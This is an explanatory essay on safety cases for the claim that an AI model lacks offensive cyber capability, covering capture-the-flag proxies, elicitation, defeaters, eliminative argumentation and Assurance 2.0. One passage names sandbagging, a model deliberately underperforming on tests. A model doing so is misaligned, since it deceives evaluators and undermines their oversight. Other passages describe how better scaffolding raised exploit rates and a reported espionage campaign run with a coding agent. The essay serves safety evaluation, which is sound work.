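# Defeaters and eliminative argumentation in the case that an AI model lacks offensive cyber capability

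## What it means to claim that a model cannot hack

In AI safety, an inability claim is the claim that a model could not cause a given harm even with no safeguards in place. For cyberattacks, the evidence is usually that the model failed hacking exercises or scored below a threshold on them, and the developer concludes that releasing it would give attackers little help. Engineers who must show that a reactor or a railway is safe write out arguments of this kind in full in an assurance case, which is called a safety case when the claim is about safety. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt such an argument. Eliminative argumentation supports a claim by listing the reasons it could be false and removing them one by one. The method is awkward to apply to hacking ability because the evidence is that the model did not succeed.

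### From failed tests to inability

Suppose a model attempts forty hacking exercises and solves none. That result covers only those exercises under one set of conditions, while the claim that the model cannot hack covers everything any user might later do with it. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list the assumptions needed to infer the claim from the result. The evaluators must have thought of every relevant route to harm. Success on the test must be necessary for success at the dangerous task, since an attacker who can succeed another way does not need the skill being tested. The evaluators must also have elicited the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these assumptions where the concern is human misuse, though many of the assumptions lack a good justification at present. They want regulators to require developers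 to publish and justify each assumption, and to halt development where the justification is inadequate.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) had described a fuller procedure some months earlier. A red team, people who play the attacker, works out how users or the model itself could cause the harm if nothing restrained the model, then designs tests that a model must be able to pass to carry out those strategies. The model must fail these tests even after training aimed at passing them, and there must be reason to think that such training reliably brings out ability. The model must also keep failing for as long as the developer offers it, even as users modify it. Finally, the red team must be about as good as real attackers at thinking of strategies. The paper singles out this last condition as hard to justify, because users wrap models in scaffolding, which is software that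 lets a model run commands and work through a task in many steps, and no red team will find the best scaffolding for every task. The developer has to argue that improvements in scaffolding will be small, or that somebody will notice them in time to test again.

Anyone who cites a capability test as a reason for release already relies on the simple inference from test results to inability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* gives this as a reason to write the inference out. Once it is written out, a critic can point to the particular line that seems false.

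### Assurance cases and where they come from

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property such as acceptable safety. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) compare it to a legal case in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*. A lawyer must explain why fingerprints and witness testimony bear on the defendant's guilt, and an assurance case must likewise explain why test results bear on the system's safety.

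The formal use of safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). It spread after the Piper Alpha oil rig in the North Sea was destroyed. The public inquiry into that disaster concluded that complying with detailed regulations was not enough to ensure safety (Zotov, 2021, *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*). By the late 1990s, military systems, offshore oil, rail and nuclear power all required explicit safety cases, according to Bishop and Bloomfield's survey in *A Methodology for Safety Case Development*. Their use in aviation has been less uniform. The AI Security Institute counts civil aviation among the industries that use safety cases, but Zotov noted in 2021 that few aviation regulators demanded them and that some operators had adopted them on their own initiative.

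Older safety-critical industries and AI developers mean somewhat different things by a safety case. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout its development that lowered the chance of harm, and test flights are one step among many. The AI cases they reviewed tend to start after development has finished and to rest on the developer having looked for faults and found none. They say this would be insufficient in any other safety-critical industry. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) raise a similar concern in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*. They argue that an assurance case can only set out reasons for safety that the design already contains, and that a system built by machine learning may lack the structure that would supply them. These criticisms apply especially strongly to an inability case, because the model usually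 wasn't designed to be bad at hacking and was only found to be bad at it in tests.

### Claims, arguments, evidence

Safety engineers usually draw their arguments as diagrams. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses a common notation, Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE), for its template of a cyber inability argument. A claim is a statement about the world. Claims near the top of the diagram tend to be vague ("the system cannot help cyberattackers") and nobody could prove them directly, so engineers replace each with more specific claims until evidence can support the lowest ones.

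Two kinds of step do most of this work. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, for instance by listing the ways in which someone might attack and making a claim about each. Substitution exchanges a claim about one thing for a claim about a similar thing, such as a test suite in place of a real network. Each step needs a side-claim: a stated condition under which the lower claims, or the evidence, support the claim above them. A small invented example, for a model M, looks like this:

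```
CLAIM: M gives attackers no dangerous help
|
|  decomposition over methods of attack
|  side-claim: the list covers every method that matters
|
+-- SUB-CLAIM: M gives no such help with phishing
|       (continues in the same way)
|
+-- SUB-CLAIM: M gives no such help with finding
    |          software vulnerabilities
    |
    |  substitution of a test suite for real targets
    |  side-claim: a model able to give such help
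    |              would have passed the suite
    |
    +-- SUB-CLAIM: M scored below the threshold
        |
        +-- EVIDENCE: scores, transcripts, review
                      of the scoring method
```

An argument step depends on its side-claim as much as on its sub-claims, although side-claims look like footnotes in such a diagram. Bloomfield and Rushby read a step from sub-claims A and B to parent claim P, with side-claim S, as "if S, then (if A and B, then P)". In ordinary logic, that is equivalent to "if S and A and B, then P". If the side-claim about the test suite is false, the scores no longer support the parent claim, even if every score is correct.

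They also separate a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful". In the diagram, the evaluators measured a score below the threshold, but the person deciding on release wants to know whether the model helps attackers. Most of the dispute over inability cases is about whether such a score shows that the model doesn't help them.

### Three arguments for safety

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a developer can make by what prevents the harm. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with ample computing power. In a control argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause the harm given the safeguards around it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the system could cause the harm but will not, because it consistently behaves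 as its developers intend.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents the inability argument as the claim that a system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it attempts to. A model's refusal to write an exploit is therefore no evidence of inability, because it reflects the model's safety training, not its skill. Barnett and Thiergart accordingly suggest that evaluators may need a version of the model without safety training.

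Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on arguments from inability, then on arguments from control and trustworthiness as models grow stronger. Even then, according to the AI Security Institute, arguments from safeguards will usually contain some claim about what the system cannot do.

### What the tests measure

Evaluators cannot test a model by having it attack a real power grid. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives ethics and cost as reasons why evaluators may be unable to run a dangerous task from end to end. Evaluators instead use proxy tasks, which stand in for real-world abilities they cannot test directly. A good proxy is feasible to run, and performance on it correlates with performance on the real task.

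The usual proxy for hacking is the capture-the-flag exercise. The organisers hide a "flag", typically a random string of characters, inside a target system, and the contestant must find and exploit a weakness to read it. Grading is easy because the contestant either produces the string or does not. Goemans and colleagues add that organisers can adjust the difficulty freely and can usually recast even a long attack on a cyber range, a simulated computer network, in this form. But a bare count of flags records only completed attacks, so a model that got nine-tenths of the way into a network would score the same as one that never started. For roughly this reason, DeepMind's researchers would prefer tests with milestones, which measure gradual progress.

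Interpreting a model's score requires a threshold for dangerous capability, which evaluators define in terms of uplift, the increase in an attacker's ability that comes from using the model. In the scheme of Goemans and colleagues, a model gives a technical non-expert uplift if that person, with its help, performs like an attacker of a higher tier, beginning with a "cybersecurity apprentice". To set the threshold, evaluators therefore need to know how non-experts and apprentices perform on the same exercises with only an internet search. They can then measure uplift by giving people the model and observing how far they get, but such trials are expensive, and volunteers may be less persistent than criminals. Alternatively, evaluators can let the model attempt the exercises as an autonomous agent. This also addresses a risk that a trial with a chat window would miss, because a skilled attacker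 may achieve more by building an agent than by asking the model for advice.

The result of a capability test depends on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, agent software, fine-tuning and computing budget. Clymer and colleagues regard supervised fine-tuning, further training on worked examples of the task, as the gold standard for inability arguments. If a model still fails after this training, that is strong evidence that it cannot do the task, at least by the strategies in the examples. But Barnett and Thiergart (2024) object in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that nobody can supply worked examples of an attack that no human has yet invented.

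### Three ways for the argument to fail

The vocabulary for doubts about such arguments comes from philosophy. John Pollock studied reasoning that is *defeasible*, meaning that the premises give good reason to believe the conclusion, but new information can take that reason away without showing any premise to be false. *Defeasible Reasoning* gives the example of a naturalist who has seen many swans, all white, and concludes that all swans are white. If the naturalist then sees a black swan in Australia, he has to give up the conclusion, even though his earlier observations are still correct.

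The black swan is a rebutting defeater, a reason to think that the claim itself is false. Pollock contrasts it with an undercutting defeater, which attacks the inference. Suppose Herbert, an ornithologist, says that not all swans are white, and then Simon, whom everyone trusts, says that Herbert is incompetent. Herbert's word is no longer a reason to believe anything about swans. But Simon has not denied that Herbert said this or given any reason to think that all swans are white, and Herbert may still be right by accident.

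Goodenough and colleagues brought these ideas into safety engineering and added a type from the argumentation theorist Henry Prakken, the undermining defeater, which is a reason to think that the evidence is wrong or unreliable. For example, the naturalist might discover that half the birds in the notebook were geese. Goodenough and colleagues write the whole pattern as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …", where E is the evidence, C is the claim, and the letters after "unless" are defeaters. The formula includes the dots because nobody ever has a complete list of defeaters.

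In the diagram for model M, a rebutting defeater gives a reason to doubt a claim, an undermining defeater a reason to doubt the evidence at the bottom, and an undercutting defeater a reason to doubt a side-claim. Each type of defeater has a clear counterpart in hacking.

Use of the model in a real attack is a rebutting defeater. In September 2025 a spying group with likely links to China used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about thirty organisations. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack methods, lists finding vulnerabilities, exploiting them and harvesting credentials among the operations that the agents performed. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is Anthropic's own account. Anyone who had claimed that this model could not help an attacker would have had to withdraw the claim, whatever the model's test scores.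 How much an incident rebuts depends on how the claim is worded. Human operators ran the campaign and split the attacks into separate tasks, so it did not rebut the narrower claim that the model could not carry out an attack without people. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports an attack run with a tool called exploit_agent. That attack may count against the narrower claim for whichever model ran inside the tool, but not against claims about weaker models.

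A broken scoring script is an undermining defeater. For example, the script may compare the model's answer with a stored flag that contains a typing error, so a model that breaks in and reports the right string gets a zero. Goodenough and colleagues put a faulty judge of success first among their typical defeaters for test results. They also list results that belong to a different version of the system, which could happen if a model's training continued after the tests. Doubts of this type are the easiest to remove, because an evaluator can feed the script a correct flag, read the transcripts, and check which version of the model was tested.

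If a test agent lacks the tools that an attacker would have, that is an undercutting defeater. The scores are accurate, but the model failed under a handicap. Barnett and Thiergart cite the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker write past the end of a block of memory. With better scaffolding from Google's Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. The 5% correctly measured the model with poor scaffolding, so it gave no support to a claim about what the model could do with better scaffolding. Sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on a test, is also an undercutting defeater, because the low score is real but does not reflect the model's ability.

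Each type of defeater requires a different response. A developer faced with a rebutting defeater has to drop or narrow the claim, while one who finds a broken script can fix it and rerun the test. An undercutting defeater is harder to resolve, because it raises the question of whether the model would have succeeded with other tools or more effort. The evaluators can run that test too, but if the model fails again, the critic can ask about still better tools.

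### Evidence from absence

Solving an exercise proves that a model can do at least that much, so success sets a lower bound on its ability. Barnett and Thiergart argue that failure does not set an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has been optimal. They say a failed test is not, on its own, strong evidence that an ability is missing. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) identifies the same gap between the behaviour evaluators observe on particular tasks and their claim that a capability is absent.

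People do reasonably conclude from failure that somebody lacks a skill, but this objection, taken at full strength, would rule out every inability case. A clear X-ray is good evidence that a bone is whole because a fracture would have shown up. Similarly, a null result, meaning a test in which the model did not succeed or did not reach the set threshold, is evidence of inability only if a capable model would have succeeded. Pollock describes an undercutting defeater as a reason to reject the proposition that the premises would not be true unless the conclusion were. For a hacking test, that proposition is that the model would not have failed unless it lacked the ability. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend choosing evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false, a preference that a likelihood ratio can express in numbers. If an exercise is so badly set up that even an expert would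 fail it, a model's failure is unsurprising and does not support the claim that the model lacks the ability.

Evaluators can test part of the condition by giving an apprentice or a stronger model the same exercises and tools. If either passes, the exercises are solvable. That result does not show whether the model under test received suitable prompts and enough attempts to demonstrate a skill it had, so the evaluators also have to defend their elicitation.

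How good the elicitation must be depends on the attacker. Barnett and Thiergart concede that for misuse, as opposed to a model acting on its own, evaluators need to find only what humans could elicit. Evaluators might be somewhat confident that they can elicit more than amateurs could, especially if they are allowed to fine-tune the model and the public is not. They lose that advantage if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and they may never have had it over a state with its own specialists and private data.

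The strength of the claim also depends on how far below the threshold the model scores. If a model fails the easiest exercises by a wide margin, elicitation would have to be very poor to hide a dangerous ability, and the AI Security Institute considers the inability argument a good one for such models. It says confidence should fall as scores approach the threshold. A model just below the threshold could cross it with modestly better tools, or could already be dangerous if the threshold was set too high.

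## Eliminative argumentation: building confidence by removing doubts

Between 2012 and 2015, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein developed eliminative argumentation at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute as a general method for assurance cases. In *Eliminative Induction*, they call a successful test result meaningless unless someone can name the doubt it removes.

### Bacon's tables and Cohen's bees

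The method descends from Francis Bacon, who complained in 1620 that people drew general conclusions from lists of favourable examples. To investigate heat, he proposed listing hot things, such as the sun's rays and lightning, in one table, similar things that were not hot in a second, and things whose heat varied in a third. The investigator then rejected every proposed explanation that was absent from something hot, was present in something that was not hot, or did not rise and fall with the heat. Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, traces this history for NASA and notes that Bacon never worked out how to grade the certainty of the remaining explanations.

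In the 1970s, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen proposed a way to grade how well tests support a claim. One of his examples is Karl von Frisch's research on whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch put sugar on a piece of blue cardboard and the bees came back to it, but they might have been following a smell or a shape, so he varied those as well. In Cohen's scheme, each field of research has a list of circumstances that can upset claims of a given type, with the most dangerous first. The first test varies the first circumstance, the second test varies the first two, and so on through *n* tests. A claim that survives as far as test *i* has a "Baconian probability" of *i* out of *n*, written *i*|*n*. Repeating a test can lower this grade by exposing an earlier mistake, but it can never raise it, because the repetition rules out nothing new.

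### An electric light, step by step

The standard example of the Carnegie Mellon method is the claim that a light will come on when someone flips the switch.

The engineer begins with rebutting defeaters, which are conditions that would make the claim false. The bulb may be defective, there may be no power, or the switch may not be connected to the bulb. She also writes down the rule that lets her infer the claim once these doubts are removed: if the bulb, the power and the connection are all in order, the light will come on. This rule has an undercutting defeater, because there may be a cause of failure she did not think of.

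Next she looks for evidence against each doubt. She shakes the bulb beside her ear and hears nothing. A broken filament often rattles, so silence is some evidence that the bulb is good. Then she doubts that evidence. Perhaps the bulb did rattle and she is hard of hearing, which would be an undermining defeater. Perhaps it is an LED bulb, which has no filament and would be silent even if dead, which would be an undercutting defeater. Silence is evidence of a working bulb only if a broken one would have rattled, and the main worry about failed hacking tests has the same form.

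She asks a colleague with good hearing to shake the bulb again and reads on its base that it has a filament. For the power, she plugs a lamp into the same circuit and it lights. She has not yet opened the wall to look at the wiring. Her argument now looks like this:

```
CLAIM: the light comes on when someone flips the switch
|
+-- UNLESS the bulb is defective
|     evidence: it does not rattle
|     +-- BUT the listener is hard of hearing      removed
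|     +-- UNLESS this type of bulb fails silently  removed
|
+-- UNLESS there is no power
|     evidence: a lamp on the same circuit lights
|     +-- BUT the lamp is on another circuit       removed
|
+-- UNLESS the switch is not connected             open
|
+-- RULE: with all three removed, the light comes on
      +-- UNLESS there is a cause nobody listed    open
```

She could raise more doubts, since the print on the bulb may be wrong or the circuit plan may be out of date. Every answer can lead to another doubt, so the method needs a stopping point. Graydon quotes the fullest statement of the method, from 2015, which marks stopping points in two ways. A rule is marked "OK" if it is a tautology, so that no exception is possible. Any other stopping point is marked "assumed OK", which means the engineer judges that a further doubt would be unproductive. A reviewer can disagree and reopen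 it.

Some doubts turn out to be true. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) lists the possible responses: fix the system, restrict the claim, show that the reported failure was not a failure, or accept less confidence. Suppose a model that supposedly cannot hack solves a hard exercise. If the developer finds that the flag had leaked into the training data, it can throw out the result. Otherwise, it has to narrow the claim or accept less confidence in it.

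An example in *Eliminative Induction* comes closer to the problem of inability. The claim is that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous, and part of the evidence is a set of logs that contain no user errors caused by the markings. Goodenough and colleagues raise three doubts about inferring the claim from these logs. There may have been too few trials to expose an ambiguity, the users may have been atypical, or the conditions of use may have been atypical. They consider the first doubt removed and leave the other two open. When a model fails a hacking test, a critic would similarly ask whether the model had enough attempts, whether the evaluators were as skilled as real attackers, and whether the exercises resembled real networks.

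### Counting the doubts

Goodenough and colleagues borrow Cohen's notation to express confidence. If the engineer has identified *n* doubts and removed *i* of them, her confidence in the claim is *i*|*n*. She counts only the doubts at the ends of the branches, because more specific doubts have replaced those higher up. The light therefore scores 3|5. The keypad scores 4|6, with three further doubts about the design review and the accuracy of the logs all removed.

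The notation 2|4 is not a fraction, and Goodenough and colleagues insist that nobody may reduce it to 1|2 or write it as 0.5, since either would hide that two doubts remain. Similarly, 0|4 means only that nobody has removed any of the four reasons to doubt the claim, not that the claim is false.

They use a program made of four blocks of code to show how far the count can diverge from a probability. The claim is that no block contains an error that makes it fail every time it runs. Suppose that one block in a thousand has such an error. Before any test, the probability that the program has none is 0.999⁴, or about 0.996. One successful test that runs three of the blocks raises this probability only to 0.999, but it raises the count from 0|4 to 3|4. They prefer the count because it shows what the test accomplished. Similarly, before anyone has tested a small, old language model, most people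 would bet heavily that it cannot break into a bank, but the count would still be zero.

More of the same evidence does not increase the number of doubts removed. If 15,000 successful runs are enough to remove a doubt about a system's reliability, another 15,000 remove no further doubt. Likewise, rerunning forty hacking exercises with the same tools and prompts removes no new doubt, unless one of the doubts was that the model had too few attempts.

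The count runs into trouble when someone uses it to judge how strong a case is. Take the claim that a model M cannot break into a company's network, with four doubts:

| Doubt | Status |
|---|---|
| The scoring script rejects correct answers | removed |
| The evaluators tested a different version of M | removed |
| M lacked tools that attackers have | open |
| The exercises are easier to defend than real networks | open |

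The score is 2|4. Suppose the evaluators replace the first doubt with three more specific ones: the stored flags contain typing errors, the script mishandles extra spaces, and the script stops reading too early. They had removed the original doubt by feeding the script correct answers in many formats, and the same check removes all three. The score rises to 4|6, but nobody has learned anything new about M, and either of the open doubts could still defeat the claim.

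Goodenough and colleagues knew of this problem. Their example program has four blocks but only two paths through it, so the same test gets a score of 3|4 if the engineer argues block by block and 1|2 if she argues path by path. They warn against comparing such scores and focus instead on the doubts that remain. One doubt remains for the program under either argument, and two remain for model M both before and after the split.

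That reply deals with splitting doubts, but a developer can also merge them. If M's developer combines the two open doubts into one, "the test conditions were unrealistic", the score becomes 2|3 and only one doubt remains open. The number of open doubts therefore depends on wording too, so a reviewer learns little from it and has to read the doubts.

Graydon further objects that the Carnegie Mellon version kept Cohen's notation but dropped what made it valid. Cohen's figure was a rank. His tests came in a fixed order and each included the ones before it, so a claim that reached test 3 had survived more than one that reached test 2. Without that order and inclusion, two arguments can both score 1|2 after removing very different doubts. Graydon's example is a claim about software that rests on a test report. One doubt is that the testers ran the wrong version of the software. The other is that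 a random memory error corrupted the report while somebody was typing it. The second is extremely unlikely, but removing it raises the score by the same amount as removing the first.

The method's defenders had already granted that doubts differ in importance, but they argued that a competent developer would not pad the list with trivial ones, just as nobody fills a safety case with negligible hazards to gain credit for dealing with them. Graydon finds this insufficient because two honest analysts can divide the same uncertainty into different numbers of doubts, as the blocks and paths show. The differences might be small enough in practice for the count to be useful, but nobody had tested this. He recommends renaming the count and telling readers that its validity is unproven.

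The damage is greater when someone uses the count to calculate confidence. Duan and colleagues, whose proposal Graydon reviews, use the numbers of removed and remaining doubts as the two parameters of a probability distribution. For model M, splitting the first doubt would raise the mean from 0.50 to 0.67. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined this technique and eleven others in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Most of the inventors had offered only an example with a plausible answer, and Graydon and Holloway found cases in which nine of the twelve techniques gave implausible answers.

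These objections do not count against listing doubts. Graydon does not raise them against an earlier approach that he helped devise. In that approach, engineers record each gap in their knowledge and justify leaving it, but they do not assign a score.

### What practitioners found

The best evidence that listing doubts is useful comes from BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system certified for use in road vehicles. The company had prepared assurance cases for it in six earlier years, and every one had satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 certification, its engineers listed doubts instead. Hobbs (2019), in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, reports that they found more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed. They fixed some at once, but others took longer, and the company had to send the certification body thirteen requests for time to fix them.

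Hobbs attributes much of this to asking a different question. QNX required programmers to publish the results of an automated check with every code change they submitted for review. When the company asked whether people followed the rule, the programmers said yes, and an audit of random samples found the same. When it asked whether anyone could think of a time someone had broken the rule, some programmers recalled that colleagues did not always repeat the check after revising a change. This had bothered them for some time but had never seemed serious enough to report.

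Another doubt concerned fault injection, in which testers deliberately introduce errors into the running system. The engineers could not rule out that these errors differed from the random ones that occur in the field, so they began making the tests more realistic. An inability case has the same kind of gap between the exercises used to test the model and real targets.

This is a company's account of its own product, and Hobbs concedes that ordinary audits could have found the problems he describes. No second team reviewed the same system by another method, so any fresh review might have found some of the twenty. But changing the question takes little effort and would suit an inability case well. Asking evaluators "Can you think of anything you would have tried with another month?" would probably draw out more doubts than asking "Did you elicit the model's full ability?", which is easy to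 answer with a yes.

Engineers can rarely remove a doubt completely. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to record partial success. Engineers rate their confidence that a doubt is resolved as unknown, low, moderate or high, and write down in advance what further evidence would justify a higher rating. The paper's example comes from air traffic control, where each aircraft has an identifying code. If two aircraft in the same airspace share a code, a controller may see one aircraft's altitude displayed as the other's.

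The claim is that if two aircraft share a code, the duplication will end within a tolerable number of seconds. One doubt is that an aircraft may arrive with a code already in use. The answer is that the software will detect the duplicate, and controllers and pilots will then resolve it. Software tests, simulations and past flight data support the claim about detection, but the simulations may have covered too few situations. The engineers based them on real operations, which gives low confidence that the coverage is sufficient. An analysis showing that the simulations include all the identified hazardous scenarios would raise that confidence to high, but nobody has done one yet. Low confidence in the coverage also limits confidence in the answer, so the engineers cannot claim high confidence that they have dealt with arriving aircraft.

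The fragment draws on a real safety case for Canada's air navigation service, but it only illustrates the technique and does not test whether it improves people's decisions. The ratings are still matters of judgement, but they are useful in an inability case because evaluators could commit to them before seeing any scores, for example to "low" if they only varied the prompts and "moderate" if they also fine-tuned the model.

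Eliminative argumentation depends on someone thinking of the doubts, and engineers can be slow to doubt their own designs. Viger's *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (2025) reports two trials in which a language model proposed the doubts. In the first, three reviewers assessed 171 machine-written defeaters. About 52% gave concrete information on what was wrong, where in the argument, and why it mattered, while about 5% were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair. In the second, eight practitioners used the tool while developing assurance cases and added about 32% of its suggestions to the cases. They found it most useful as a check after making their own first list.

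Viger argues that this is a relatively safe use of a model that makes things up, because a bad suggestion creates false doubt rather than false confidence, and an engineer reviews it anyway. That is true of each suggestion on its own, but a team that has worked through a model's long list may still come to believe the list is complete. In the same study, the model missed about 23% of the doubts, which only the people found, and the people missed about 30%, which only the model found. The study had only eight practitioners, so the exact figures deserve little weight, and language models have improved a great deal since.

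### The doubt that nobody listed

Diemert and colleagues acknowledge that an engineer who lists doubts no longer has to ask whether her evidence fully supports the claim, but must instead ask whether she has identified every doubt. They suggest a further argument that the list is complete, for instance that experienced people drew it up by a systematic procedure. Any remaining uncertainty is a residual risk, a doubt that the engineer has not removed but judges small enough to accept openly.

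*The Nature and Limits of Eliminative Reasoning* (2026), the abstract of a UC Irvine talk, describes philosophers' recurring observation that influential arguments by elimination in the history of science have collapsed because of alternatives their proponents could not have foreseen. Goodenough and colleagues argue that every safety case has this problem, and that their method at least lets a reviewer see where the engineer stopped.

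For the electric light, that reply is good enough. The circuit has a handful of parts, each designed to do one thing, and electricians know the common ways they fail. If the engineer has forgotten something, she can find out by flipping the switch.

Engineers can sometimes support a claim that something is impossible. Goodenough and Weinstock (2015), in *Using a Perfect Argument in an Imperfect World*, consider the claim that an unauthenticated user cannot start an engine. The evidence is a proof that no such user can reach the engine-start state in a model of the authentication protocol. The proof may contain a bug, the theorem may not express the property that matters, or the model may not match the real engine. Those doubts are serious, but the proof covers every route through the model, so nobody needs to list the routes.

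Evaluators have no comparable proof for a general-purpose language model. Engineers did not build it from parts whose known functions rule out hacking, and the routes to a successful attack include every prompt, tool, division of labour and course of further training that a user might try. Some of these will not exist until after release. Attackers also have a motive to look for routes that the evaluators missed and to keep quiet about any they find, whereas no one is looking for a flaw that the electrician overlooked. No single test would reveal a forgotten route in the way that flipping a switch reveals a wiring fault. A developer can only argue that the doubt about unlisted routes is small, and has to record it as a residual risk.

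## Assurance 2.0: how an open doubt affects the whole argument

Eliminative argumentation gives a developer a list of removed and open doubts, but it has no strict rule for how an open doubt affects the claims above it. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) supplies one. Bloomfield and Rushby designed Assurance 2.0, a stricter form of Claims Arguments Evidence, mainly for conventional systems such as flight controls and nuclear power plants.

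### Indefeasible confidence

The aim of an Assurance 2.0 case is indefeasible confidence, which means the developer must be confident both that the top claim is true and that no overlooked or unresolved doubt could change that judgement. She must examine every doubt, but she may accept one that she judges too small to matter. She has finished when no credible new information would change the decision.

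Bloomfield and Rushby want every step of the argument to be deductive, meaning that the parent claim must be true if the sub-claims and the side-claim are true. If the sub-claims only "strongly suggest" the parent claim, the step has a gap that may conceal a safety flaw. A model's failure on tests likewise only suggests that it lacks offensive cyber capability. To make this step deductive, a developer has to add side-claims about everything the tests leave out, such as other routes to harm and better elicitation.

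Some of these side-claims are impossible to prove. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that engineers cannot know they have identified every ordinary hazard, so a step that goes through a list of hazards means only that the engineers know of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe. Aircraft engineers can at least check their list against decades of accident investigations, but nobody has a comparable record of what people do with a newly released language model.

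### True, false and unsupported

Every claim in the case has one of three values: true, false or unsupported. Unsupported means that the argument for the claim is incomplete or that somebody has challenged it. It does not mean that the claim is probably false. The values pass upward from the bottom of the diagram by fixed rules:

| Part of the case | Effect |
|---|---|
| Claim with nothing beneath it | unsupported |
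| Claim that the developer marks and justifies as an assumption | true |
| Ordinary step | parent is true if all sub-claims and the side-claim are true, otherwise unsupported |
| Ordinary defeater, shown to be false | no effect on the claim it challenges |
| Ordinary defeater, shown to be true or not yet investigated | the claim it challenges is unsupported |
| Defeater that the developer accepts as a residual risk | counts as false |

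In the earlier diagram for model M, the branch on software vulnerabilities had a side-claim that a model able to give dangerous help would have passed the test suite. Suppose every claim in the diagram is true, and then a reviewer attaches a note to that side-claim, without evidence: "The agent had no debugger." (A debugger lets a programmer pause a program and inspect its memory.) The side-claim is now unsupported, which makes the claim about vulnerabilities unsupported, and in turn the top claim. The top claim stays unsupported even though the phishing branch is still true.

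If a developer has removed 49 of 50 doubts, the top claim is still unsupported under the rules of Assurance 2.0, just as it would be if all 50 were open. The Software Engineering Institute's notation, by contrast, counts the removed doubts and would give 49|50, which looks like a strong case.

A bare suspicion therefore has the same effect on a claim as a proven flaw. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this because the claim is unresolved either way, and a reader can tell what to do next from the defeater's own value. If the defeater is unsupported, somebody has to investigate it, and if it is true, the developer has to change the case. The rule lets any reviewer block the conclusion with a vague worry until somebody answers it. That seems acceptable in an inability case, since the developer has the logs and can quickly check whether the agent had a debugger.

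The opposite and more serious problem is that Clarissa, the method's software, treats every step as sound until someone attaches a defeater to it. If nobody has criticised an inability case, Clarissa will therefore mark every claim in it as true, including the top one, provided that the case's parts connect and it ends in evidence or assumptions. Bloomfield and colleagues call this property validity. They distinguish it from soundness, which requires people to read the written justification of each step and find it convincing, so a developer who shows only that the diagram is valid has shown very little.

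### What can happen to a doubt

Suppose the reviewer finds that the agent's configuration file lists no debugger. Her defeater is now sustained, meaning that a sound argument supports it, and the developer has to change the case. The evaluators install a debugger and rerun the exercises. If M still fails, the new scores replace the old ones, and the developer can mark the defeater as addressed and keep it as a comment.

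Suppose instead that the file does list a debugger. The developer can then refute the defeater with this evidence, or with a second defeater aimed at the reviewer's argument. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that the second defeater must raise a concern of its own. If the developer claims A, the reviewer replies "not A", and the developer replies "not not A", the developer has only restated A. A refuted defeater is retired, which means it no longer affects any claim but stays in the file so that the next person with the same doubt can find the answer.

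Safety engineers disagree about whether the people who assess a case should see these exchanges. Bloomfield et al. quote a colleague, Shankar, who holds that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". For a claim that a model lacks a capability, the debate is probably more useful, because a reader who sees only the final scores cannot tell how hard the evaluators tried to raise them.

The developer can also accept a defeater as a residual risk. The defeater then counts as false, and the claims above it can be true again. Because this is an easy way to close a case, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) requires the developer to show that the likelihood of having misjudged the doubt, combined with the worst possible consequences, falls below a threshold for concern. Small doubts of one type may also add up to a large one, so ten might be acceptable where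 a hundred are not. An inability case tends to accumulate such doubts, because every exercise is a little simpler than a real network.

Judging whether a doubt is small can be the hardest part. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to a claim that monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within a day. The evidence for this claim had a defeater, and the paper could continue its analysis only by assuming, for the sake of the exercise, that the remaining doubt was minor. A developer who accepts the doubt about unlisted routes to a cyberattack faces the same difficulty. Because the consequences could be severe, the doubt is acceptable only if it is very unlikely to be true, and there is no obvious way to measure how likely it is.

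### Exact defeaters and the direction of an inference

The note about the debugger is an exploratory defeater. It gives a reason to question a claim without stating that the claim is false. M might have failed with a debugger too, so even a sustained exploratory defeater only makes the claim unsupported.

An exact defeater is the negation of the claim it points to, so one is true exactly when the other is false. If the defeater is unsupported, so is the claim. Bloomfield and colleagues use exact defeaters to bring eliminative argumentation into their method. In their version of the electric light example, the exact defeater is that the light does not work.

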